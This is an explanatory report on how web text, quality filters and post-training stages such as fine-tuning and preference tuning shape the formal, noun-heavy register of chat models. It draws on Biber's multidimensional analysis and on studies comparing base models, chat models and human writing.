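# How training text and human feedback shape the register of chat models

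## Register, and the stages of training that can change it

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers written requests in prose. It begins as a language model, which learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Users soon recognise the prose of these programs, which tends to be formal, heavy with nouns, neatly laid out and polite. Tracing these traits to their origins requires terms for describing kinds of writing and an outline of the training.

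Suppose someone asks why their bread has not risen. A friend might answer, "Oh, that'll be the yeast. How old is it? I'd get a new packet, and don't leave the dough by the window this time or you'll be waiting all day." The entry in a baking manual might read, "Insufficient rising usually indicates inactive yeast or a low ambient temperature. Replacement of the yeast and a warmer environment for the dough should resolve the problem."

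The advice is much the same, but either answer would sound odd in the other's place. The friend is talking to one person in real time and can ask questions, while the manual's author is writing for strangers and has had time to revise.

### Register, style and dialect

Linguists call this kind of variation register. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including people's purposes in it. On their account, the link between situation and wording is functional. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other, and a news report has few of them because its author is addressing nobody in particular. Very few registers have words or constructions that no other register uses. Conversation and news reports, for example, both use nouns and pronouns, but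 in different proportions. A single sentence is therefore weak evidence about register, which has to be studied through rates over many texts.

Style, in Biber and Conrad's usage, belongs to an author or a period, and its features reflect aesthetic preference, whereas register features serve a communicative function. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) define dialect by the social background of the community that produces the language, such as its nation, region, class or ethnicity. A nurse from Glasgow who writes up a patient's notes and then texts her sister changes register, but may well sound Scottish in both.

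The line between style and register is less clear in practice. Computer scientists use "style" for almost any attribute of a text. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) point out that formality, a common example of style in computer science papers, is closer to register. They also cite the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that authors differ partly because they write in subtly different registers.

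The ideas of register, style and dialect all apply to chat models. An explanatory tone suits an answer to a stranger's written question, but in a line of film dialogue it is a mistake of register. A favourite image that a model uses in both recipes and eulogies isn't suited to the situation in this way, and looks more like style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, coin the word "aidiolect" for the habits of one model. Whether a model writes "colour" or "color" is a matter of dialect. Register probably deserves most of the attention, since it tends to explain more of the variation in grammar and vocabulary than dialect does, according to earlier work cited in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022).

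Grieve and colleagues go further and conclude that any language model is a model of whatever variety of language its training corpus represents, even if nobody has ever described that variety. They treat a variety as a population of texts, distinguished by who produced them, in what context and when, and a corpus as a sample from that population. On this view, no model can simply be a model of "ordinary English". They remark that the dialogue ChatGPT models is much less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation.

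### Biber's dimensions

The standard way to compare registers numerically comes from a 1988 study by the linguist Douglas Biber. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) describes the procedure, called multidimensional analysis. A program counted 67 linguistic features, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and prepositions, in every text of two English corpora that covered 15 written and 6 spoken registers. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding variables that rise and fall together, then grouped the features into a few clusters. Finally, Biber interpreted what purpose the features in each cluster might share and named the cluster accordingly.

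Six dimensions resulted, each a scale with two ends:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Situation-dependent reference | Explicit, self-contained reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract content | Non-abstract content |
| 6 | On-line elaboration | Tightly integrated information |

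The label "situation-dependent reference" covers wording that a listener can interpret only by knowing the time and place, such as "over there". "On-line" here means that the speaker is adding information while talking.

The first dimension matters most here, and the two answers about bread are near opposite ends of it. The friend's answer has four contractions in thirty words, a question, an "I" and a "you". These are involved features, which go with interaction, personal feeling and speech produced on the spot. The manual's answer has none of them. Eight of its twenty-six words are nouns and five are adjectives placed before a noun ("inactive yeast", "ambient temperature"). Writers use nouns and adjectives this way to pack information tightly when they have time to edit.

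A text's score on a dimension is the sum of its scores on the features in the cluster, minus its scores on the features from the opposite end. In Biber's data, face-to-face conversation averages about 35 on Dimension 1, personal letters about 20, general fiction close to zero and academic prose about −15, with official documents lower still. Register categories account for 84 per cent of the variation in these scores. Studies of Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech, and even studies confined to written texts, have since found a similar scale, with verbs and pronouns at one end and nouns with their modifiers at the other.

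Researchers now apply the same six scales to language models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), for instance, compares models and people on each one. But Biber derived the scales from twentieth-century human texts, and his features do not include bullet points, bold headings or a preference for particular words. A model could match human scores on all six scales and still be easy to spot, so researchers need other measures as well.

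### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Recipes vary, but the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fully open model, gives a typical current order: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The last three make up post-training.

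The pretraining corpus is mostly public web pages that have passed a quality filter. At each point in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually follows. This objective favours no particular register, and a good base model continues a text in the register it began in, whether the text is a statute or a quarrel. The mix of registers it learns from depends on what people post publicly rather than keep private, and on what the filter removes. The later phases can change that mix again. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open family of models, describes a mid-training mix meant to give the model an early start on reasoning and a large collection of science-focused PDFs for the long-document phase. Training on expository prose at this stage might well push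 a model towards the informational end before it sees any assistant answers, although the recipe alone does not establish that it does.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on requests paired with example answers written by people or other models. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now in the example answers. Web text comes from thousands of situations, whereas nearly all the examples show an assistant replying to someone it does not know. The model picks up the length, layout and opening phrases of these answers as it learns to do the assistant's job. If an older chat model wrote the answers, the new model picks up that model's habits too. Post-training also changes how a model responds to a passage of text. When Milička and colleagues gave base models the first part of a document, the models continued it. Instruction-tuned models tended to summarise the passage,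 rate it or answer questions in it, until the researchers added an instruction to continue.

In preference tuning, a rater sees several answers to the same request and judges which is better. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers first train a reward model to predict such judgements, then adjust the chat model so that its answers score highly. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model and makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods penalise the model for straying far from the reference model it started from. The risk to register differs from that in SFT because the model is trained to win comparisons rather than to reproduce a text. If answers with headings or a warm first sentence win slightly more often, these features can become more common, even if no rater noticed them. In principle, a habit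 can become more common than it was in any text the model learned from.

Many recipes add a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, DPO starts from the final SFT model and the verifiable-reward rounds start from the final DPO model. Nobody judges the prose in those last rounds, so any change they make to register would be a side effect.

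After training, the developer usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it changes the context the model is continuing, and the effect can be large. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, continue the same human texts under a one-paragraph instruction and under the long system prompt that had leaked from ChatGPT. On Biber's dimensions, the texts written under the long prompt were more like those of GPT-4 and its successors than like GPT-3.5-turbo's own texts under the short instruction. Some of the register that users attribute to training may therefore come from a system prompt they never see.

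### Comparing a base model with its chat version

A feature of the chat voice could therefore come from pretraining text, from example answers, or from ratings, which may have created the feature or strengthened one that was already there. The rest of this report is about which features come from which source.

Comparing a base model with its own chat version helps show which stages of training changed the register. The two share an architecture and a pretraining corpus, so anything that only the chat version does must have arisen after pretraining. Comparing chat models with people cannot separate the stages, since all of them contribute to the difference. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared base and chat versions of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same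 style, and compared the result with what the human had written next. The base models were closer than the tuned ones to human rates of most features, and the researchers concluded that the selection of training texts could not be the whole explanation. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, made the design stricter by keeping only continuations within 20 per cent of the human one's length.

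Mahapatra (2026) disagrees, concluding in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that tuning does not make the divergence from human text worse. The paper counted 24 features in four base–chat pairs and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. In three of the four pairs, the average overuse of features at least doubled. In the small OLMo model, it rose from 8 to 105 times the human baseline, and even that increase was not significant, probably because one feature, headings, accounts for most of the average.

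Mahapatra's proposed mechanism deserves more weight than the null result. Web text includes every kind of document, while users mostly ask for explanations, which have more headings and lists than the average page. Even a model that had learned the web's statistics perfectly would therefore use more headings in its answers than the corpus average. Having the base and chat models continue the same human-written passage largely solves this problem, but their inputs still differ slightly because the chat model needs an instruction to continue the text and the base model does not.

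A base model's training text may also include other models' output. Milička and colleagues note that nobody can rule this out for recent base models such as Llama. They prefer OpenAI's older davinci-002, which they liken to steel made before the first atomic tests. If a pretraining corpus contains chat-model prose, the base model will already show some of the chat register, and researchers who compare it with a chat model will attribute that register to web text when it came from another model's post-training.

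Even a well-controlled comparison between a base model and its chat version shows only the combined effect of all the training after pretraining. Suppose a construction appears once per thousand words in the base model and five times in the chat model. SFT could have raised the rate to five and preference tuning left it there, but equally, SFT could have raised it to two and preference tuning to five, or SFT could have raised it to eight and preference tuning lowered it to five. Reinhart and colleagues could not separate these effects because the developers of the models they studied had not published how the tuning worked, and for GPT-4o they had no untuned version to compare.

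Separating the effects of each training stage requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage. A few open projects release these. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, the Apertus models and OLMo 3, where three lines of post-training branch from a single base model: "Think" for explicit reasoning, "Instruct" for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how varied the outputs remained after each stage of three such lines. The Think line lost variety mainly at SFT and the Instruct line mainly at DPO, while the line without SFT kept a median of 94 per cent of the base model's diversity. These results concern variety rather than register, but if the stage with the most effect can differ between two models with the same base, a result about register from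 one training recipe may not hold for another.

The open models may also lack the habit a researcher wants to trace. *Not X, but When* (2026) looked for a "not X, but Y" mannerism in Mandarin answers from twelve open checkpoints, including base, SFT and DPO versions. Ten of the twelve used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, below the human rate of 0.94, while commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. The published training stages of those open models therefore do not reproduce the mannerism seen in the commercial ones.

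## How chat-model prose differs from human writing

To trace the chat register to a stage of training, researchers first have to measure how it differs from human prose, and a fair comparison is hard to arrange. If a model's essay has more nouns than a student's, the difference may just come from a drier topic. Continuation tests largely avoid this problem by having the model continue a human text from partway through, so that the model and the human author write on the same subject for the same readers.

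### Continuing a human text

Milička and colleagues used BE21, a collection of contemporary British texts in many genres, and Koditex, a similar Czech collection. Sixteen models, some in several settings, continued the first 500 words of each text. A program then scored every continuation, and both parts of every human original. It scored the English texts on Biber's six dimensions and the Czech texts on eight dimensions that an earlier study had derived from Czech texts.

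Human writers drift too. In the English collection, the second part of a text was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first on Dimension 1, so a shift in a model's continuation means little until one knows how much people shift. The score for a model on dimension $d$ is therefore

$$b_d = \frac{\text{mean of (human second part} - \text{model continuation)}}{\text{standard error of (human second part} - \text{human first part)}}$$

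Suppose, for example, that the human second parts average 10 on Dimension 1 and the continuations average 4, a difference of 6. If there are 100 texts and the gaps between the two human parts have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 5/√100 = 0.5 and the model scores 6/0.5 = 12. The model's average is subtracted from the human average, so a positive score on this dimension means that the model was more informational. To get a single figure per model, the researchers treat the dimension scores as coordinates and take the distance from zero. A model with 12 on Dimension 1, 5 on Dimension 3 and zero elsewhere would get √(12² + 5²) = 13.

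The standard error shrinks as the collection grows, so with 400 texts the same six-point difference would score 24. The score is therefore suitable for ranking models on one collection, but not for comparing collections.

In English, most models shifted the text towards the informational end of Dimension 1 and towards explicit reference on Dimension 3. The shift on Dimension 3 was the most consistent and often very large. Most models also moved towards the "non-abstract" end of Dimension 5, which largely means they used fewer passives. They reproduced the degree of narrative well. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human originals, and its overall distance from them was about the same as the distance between the two human parts. The old base model davinci-002 also matched them very well on explicit reference, but it shifted significantly on three other dimensions.

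One of the texts was a memoir whose author reflects, in short, chatty sentences, on her habit of saying "Hope so!" Llama's base model continued it in much the same voice, but GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, had no systematic effect, but there was at least one striking exception. In text-completion mode, GPT-3.5-turbo did very well at temperature 1 but came second from last at temperature 0. The system prompt mattered more, and ChatGPT's long system prompt caused roughly the same shift in GPT-3.5-turbo's prose in every genre.

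Models matched human style less closely in Czech than in English. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall distance of nearly 40, only slightly below the worst models' scores in English. Part of this gap may arise because the Czech figure sums over eight dimensions rather than six and comes from a different collection. But some models also missed the human style on all eight Czech dimensions, whereas none missed it on all six English ones, and the researchers found no true base model that could write usable Czech.

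### The grammar behind the scores

Dimension scores don't show which constructions are responsible. Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 of Biber's features one by one, in continuations of English texts that ranged from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They started from 12,000 texts and kept the 8,290 for which all six of their models had produced something usable. These are the rates for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

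| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Smiling at the crowd*, she sat down" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he left* surprised nobody" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal co-ordination | "trust and respect" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | about half |

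A typical GPT-4o sentence in the data is "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The tuned versions of Llama 3 shared the first four tendencies, but the base versions stayed near human rates. The 70-billion-parameter Llama deviated from human writing in much the same ways as the 8-billion-parameter one.

GPT-4o writes dense, noun-heavy prose but uses few passives (see the last row of the table), whereas people who write such prose tend to use plenty of them. This counts against the idea that chat models simply write like textbooks. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found the same mixture in an older model, ChatGPT-3.5. Their new factor analysis of human and ChatGPT texts produced a dimension with nominalisations and phrasal co-ordination at one end and adverbs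 and passives at the other. This dimension separated the machine texts from the human ones, and earlier register studies had not regularly found anything like it.

Vocabulary also differs. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. Such ratios can be misleading, because a word that people rarely use can reach a high ratio with few appearances, but "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of GPT-4o's texts. The overuse is partly a mistake of register, since such words are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in a news report, as Reinhart and colleagues point out.

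These differences are regular enough that a program can often identify a text's source. Reinhart and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, to tell people and the six models apart using only the 66 features. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It mistook only 4.2 per cent of machine texts for human writing. Classifiers trained to tell people from a single model were typically 93 to 98 per cent accurate. Their accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, and those trained on base Llama did no better than chance. The classifiers had evidently learned patterns that were partly specific to particular models and kinds of text.

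### Describing a register without showing one

Few users give a model five hundred words of human prose to imitate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* tests the more common case, in which the prompt describes a situation and includes none of the original text. In its register-aware evaluation, seven tuned open models wrote conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, amateur fiction and BBC news.

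The evaluation compares whole collections rather than single texts. Its measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses Biber's features to compare the similarity of texts within each collection with their similarity across the two. It is zero only when the features have the same distribution in both. The researchers repeatedly drew pairs of samples from the human texts to establish how much two sets of 600 human texts usually differ. In every register, the difference between each model's texts and the human texts fell outside that range.

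Qwen 3 models came closest to human language in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in papers and instructions. Conversation was especially hard, and all seven models made it less involved than real talk. Including one to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. The fiction template may have made the results worse because it started every answer with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is not how stories on a writing forum begin. Rewording the prompts changed the distances but not the ranking of the models, though the researchers tried this only for conversation.

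Compared with people, the models used more ordinary nouns (those not formed from verbs or adjectives) in conversation, fiction and instructions, but fewer in academic papers. This suggests that their style differs less between registers than human style does. Within four of the five registers, all except conversation, their texts also varied less from one another than human texts did.

If chat models have a default register close to expository prose, their continuations should be easiest to spot in the registers furthest from it. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) offers some support for this. Abbas took 600 of Reinhart and colleagues' texts and had a program guess which of two continuations was human by picking the one closer in style to the opening. The program was right every time for podcast transcripts but only 55 per cent of the time for academic prose, barely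 better than chance. GPT-4o could still tell the academic continuations apart, picking the human one in 73 per cent of cases against its own text and 87 per cent against Llama's.

Dentella and colleagues tested how far ChatGPT-3.5 shifts between registers. They asked it for student essays and encyclopaedia entries on the same topics as 50 human essays and 50 Wikipedia entries, then compared the use of common function words such as "that" and "of". The human essays differed widely from the Wikipedia entries. ChatGPT's essays and entries differed less, by an amount that depended on the prompt. The prompts "Write a college argumentative essay" and "Write a Wikipedia article" produced a clear difference. When the researchers told the model to pretend to be a college student and write 1,000 words of either kind, the difference on the main scale disappeared. With both sets of prompts, ChatGPT's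 essays resembled human encyclopaedia entries more than human essays.

Something in post-training probably explains more of the narrow range of chat-model prose than one suggested cause, that models have no communicative needs of their own and cannot read those of other people. Base Llama has no more communicative needs than its tuned version, yet it follows a human writer's register much better.

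### Rewriting people's essays

A model revising a user's essay has a topic, an argument and a voice to preserve. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so the students' own revisions serve as a baseline for the models' versions.

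The students' changes typically moved the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. When the models were given a general instruction to improve the essay, pronouns fell by 40 to 60 per cent and adjectives rose by 57 to 90 per cent, while GPT-5-mini also increased nouns by 27 per cent. When the models were asked for minimal edits, pronouns still fell by 31 to 56 per cent and adjectives rose by 40 to 87 per cent.

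The models made these students' writing impersonal even though it consisted of opinion pieces, so what users ask for can't fully explain the shift. Part of the fall in pronouns must come from changes in content, since the models often cut anecdotes, which contain "I" and "my".

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o-mini. Compared with the control group's essays, those by heavy users of the model had half as many pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives. This is weaker evidence than the editing study, because participants chose how much to use the model, and heavy users may write differently to begin with.

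Other rewriting studies also find that models make prose denser, but they disagree on some details. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models paraphrasing scientific text made it denser and its syntax more complex. It associated conjunctions with the human versions, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues saw co-ordinating conjunctions rise in all three models. The finding that models make prose denser seems much more reliable than a claim about any one word class.

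Researchers also disagree about whether models change only the style of a text. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished Reddit posts and scientific papers, and 87 per cent of the scores for similarity of meaning between original and rewrite were above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, report that conclusions changed. Asked to correct only the grammar of one essay, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" from "perhaps America is not ready" and added a condition under which America would be ready. Automatic similarity scores depend heavily on topic, so they would probably be high for those two sentences.

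### One AI style or many

The results so far are largely similar. In the register-aware evaluation, all seven models overused participial clauses and nominalisations in all five registers, except for the Qwen models in fiction. Reinhart and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o and tuned Llama overused the same constructions. When models from three companies edited student essays, they pushed the prose in the same direction.

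The common style of chat models may be an average of human styles in newspaper prose, but it can't be one in general, because GPT-4o uses participial clauses at five times the average human rate. The newspaper evidence comes from *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025), which parsed real New York Times articles and imitations by six models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the human writers differed more from each other than from any of the models, so that the models act as an "average" writer.

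Chat models are also easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of answers to the same requests from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced accuracy, which points to word choice rather than sentence structure, but accuracy also stayed above 90 per cent after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers. In a related test on four smaller tuned models, telling them to write plain text without lists or bold type lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 91.4 per cent. Answers from one model at different sampling settings were almost impossible to distinguish, so the differences come from the models rather than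 the sampling settings.

In her Scientific American article *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Rudnicka (2025) compares short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse. On a standard authorship test, where a smaller number means a closer match, a sample of ChatGPT's texts scored 0.92 against the rest of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 against Gemini's. A single topic can't establish a model's general habits, but the larger studies make the result believable.

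Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well these traces survive rewriting. A simple classifier, choosing between eight models from different families, identified the source of an answer 81 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. The researchers then had another model paraphrase every answer in full, and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent, still far above chance. Two Llama models were much harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 61 to 72 per cent against 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are lower than those in Sun and colleagues' study, but they don't show that models have grown more alike, because the classifier was simpler, had far fewer answers to learn from and had more models to choose between.

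The two bodies of evidence are compatible because a classifier needs only a small, consistent difference between models, which can exist even when both differ from human writing in the same direction. GPT-4o and tuned Llama both overuse nominalisations, for instance, but GPT-4o uses words like "barely" more often than people do and Llama uses them less often. Models seem to differ from each other most in vocabulary. In Modarres and colleagues' test, a classifier using only words and short letter sequences identified the model 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent using measures based mainly on grammar and vocabulary statistics, and 52 per cent using layout and punctuation. "One AI style" is therefore a reasonable name for a shared grammatical tendency, but it doesn't cover everything that users recognise in a particular chatbot.

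A verbal habit found in every company's models calls for a cause they share, such as similar web text or raters with similar tastes. A habit peculiar to one model could come from its developer's own example answers or from chance. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained under controlled conditions to investigate what produces such model-specific traces. Modarres and colleagues cite research in which models could be told apart even though they differed only in details like their random starting values or the order of the training data.

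### How far the findings reach newer models

Most of the detailed grammatical evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025. Dentella and colleagues collected their texts in November 2023, and Reinhart and colleagues' table of rates describes GPT-4o. Modarres and colleagues include more recent models, such as DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemma 4, but they compare models with each other rather than with people.

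*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent style, from a sample of their reviews. Most of the models' texts remained clearly distinct from the reviewers' own, even when the prompt included explicit advice on style. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to be an exception, but a check for overlap showed that it had reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors repeat themselves.

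So newer models still had trouble leaving their own style when a prompt asked them to. But Gupta and Ishihara measured stylistic distance with a neural network trained to recognise authors, which doesn't show how often models use individual constructions. Finding out whether GPT 5.2 still uses participial clauses at five times the human rate would require repeating Reinhart and colleagues' counts.

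## What public web text contains and which of it the filters keep

For most models, the pretraining corpus starts as a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and stores a copy of each page. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of these copies.

Crawled pages come without register labels. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, added them to HPLT v2, a corpus in 193 languages that they built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Most of its pages date from between 2012 and 2022. These are the shares for English:

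| Register | Typical documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 3.3% |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 1.8% |
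| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 0.2% |
| More than one label | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

News has no row in the table because it is counted under Narrative, of which it is probably the largest part. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) lists about 404 billion tokens of English news in a less thoroughly cleaned version of the corpus, compared with 545 billion for Narrative. A register's share can also differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. Opinion is 5.4 per cent of the documents in the table but about 15 per cent of the tokens the paper lists for the nine main registers.

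Most of this text is prose written for strangers. Forums are the only common category in which people address each other, and private conversation is missing. Preparing the text removes more interaction. For example, Burchell and colleagues set their extraction tool to leave out comments, so their corpus can contain a news article without the readers' discussion below it.

The labels come from a classifier that Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) developed with 72,504 labelled documents in 16 languages and described in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. It gives each document a separate score for every register, and Burchell and colleagues kept any label that scored at least 0.4. A travel blog that scored 0.7 on Narrative and 0.5 on Opinion would get both labels, but with a threshold of 0.6 it would get only Narrative.

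The classifier's F1 score, which falls with both wrong labels and missed ones, averages 77 per cent on the five languages used to tune it and 66 per cent on eleven others. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) points out that human annotators also agree relatively little, and that some pages fit several registers or none. The table is good evidence that informational prose far outweighs discussion, but the one-point gap between discussion and opinion is weak evidence that either is more common.

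### Which registers raise benchmark scores

Myntti and colleagues tested what each register contributes to a model's abilities. They trained small models of the same design, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and varied only the text. They used a single register for some models and an equal mixture of several for others. They then tested each model on nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, common sense, physical reasoning and similar skills.

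| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| How-to, descriptions, pages that are both how-to and informational, and opinion | 47.5% |
| The same, plus narrative | 47.2% |
| The same, plus narrative and discussion | 46.4% |
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people only | 45.2% |
| How-to only | 44.7% |
| Opinion only | 44.7% |
| Narrative only | 44.1% |
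| Discussion only | 43.1% |
| Spoken only | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion only | 39.3% |
| Lyrical only | 35.8% |

The gaps between single registers are large enough to take seriously. The mixtures are much closer together, and since there was only one model for each, a difference of less than a point could easily be chance. Adding discussion also reduced every other register's share of the mixture from a fifth to a sixth, so the drop from 47.2 to 46.4 per cent does not necessarily mean that forum text did harm.

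The models also had different strengths that the averages don't show. The how-to model was among the best at physical reasoning and among the worst on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while the narrative model did well on questions about social situations. None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model can hold a conversation or write a song.

A corpus builder who selects text by these scores has good reason to prefer explanations and instructions over interviews, forum threads or lyrics, which would push the corpus towards expository prose. But formality alone doesn't explain the scores, since reviews and opinion blogs turned out to be valuable and professionally edited news did not.

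### How a quality filter works

Model builders usually select text with a quality filter and rarely by register. For several years the best-known filter was the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022).

The researchers first chose reference texts as examples of good writing: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Mainstream news sites are the most common sources in OpenWebText. The researchers took 80 million words from each of the three and compared them with 240 million words of Common Crawl.

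They then trained a classifier to tell the reference texts from the crawl. It used logistic regression, which turns the words and short phrases in a page into a score between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Here $x_i$ measures how much phrase $i$ appears in the page, and $b$ and the weights $w_i$ are numbers that the classifier learns. A phrase that is more typical of the reference texts tends to get a positive weight, which raises the score. The classifier was 91.7 per cent accurate on text outside its training data. Its score estimates how likely a page is to have come from the reference texts, not how well the page is written. The builders call pages that resemble those texts "high quality".

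The last step is to score every crawled page and decide which to keep. Builders can drop all pages below a threshold, as those of the open corpus RedPajama did at 0.25 with a related classifier. GPT-3's developers instead made high-scoring pages more likely to enter the corpus, so some low-scoring pages were included. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists these choices alongside those for other models. Some builders used rules instead of a classifier. DeepMind's rules for Gopher exclude pages that are too short or repetitive, or that contain too few common words such as "the" and "of".

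### Whose pages score well

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers, which they could match to local statistics. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values or a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

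Subject matter had much larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election would score 35 points higher than one about food. With topic and length held constant, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. These pronouns belong to Biber's involved features, so the filter would move a corpus slightly towards the informational end of Dimension 1.

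The filter's scores were a poor measure of quality in other senses. Reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. On essays from an English proficiency test, the scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on travelling in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience.

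Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of authors by using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, where people and organisations describe themselves. They ran six quality filters and four English-detection programs on another page from each site. With a GPT-3-style filter, 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages fell in the bottom tenth of scores, while 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages were in the top tenth. One of the English detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained many foreign names.

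Lucy and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', even within the same topic. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. This suggests that the filters do not simply favour polished, impersonal writing. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

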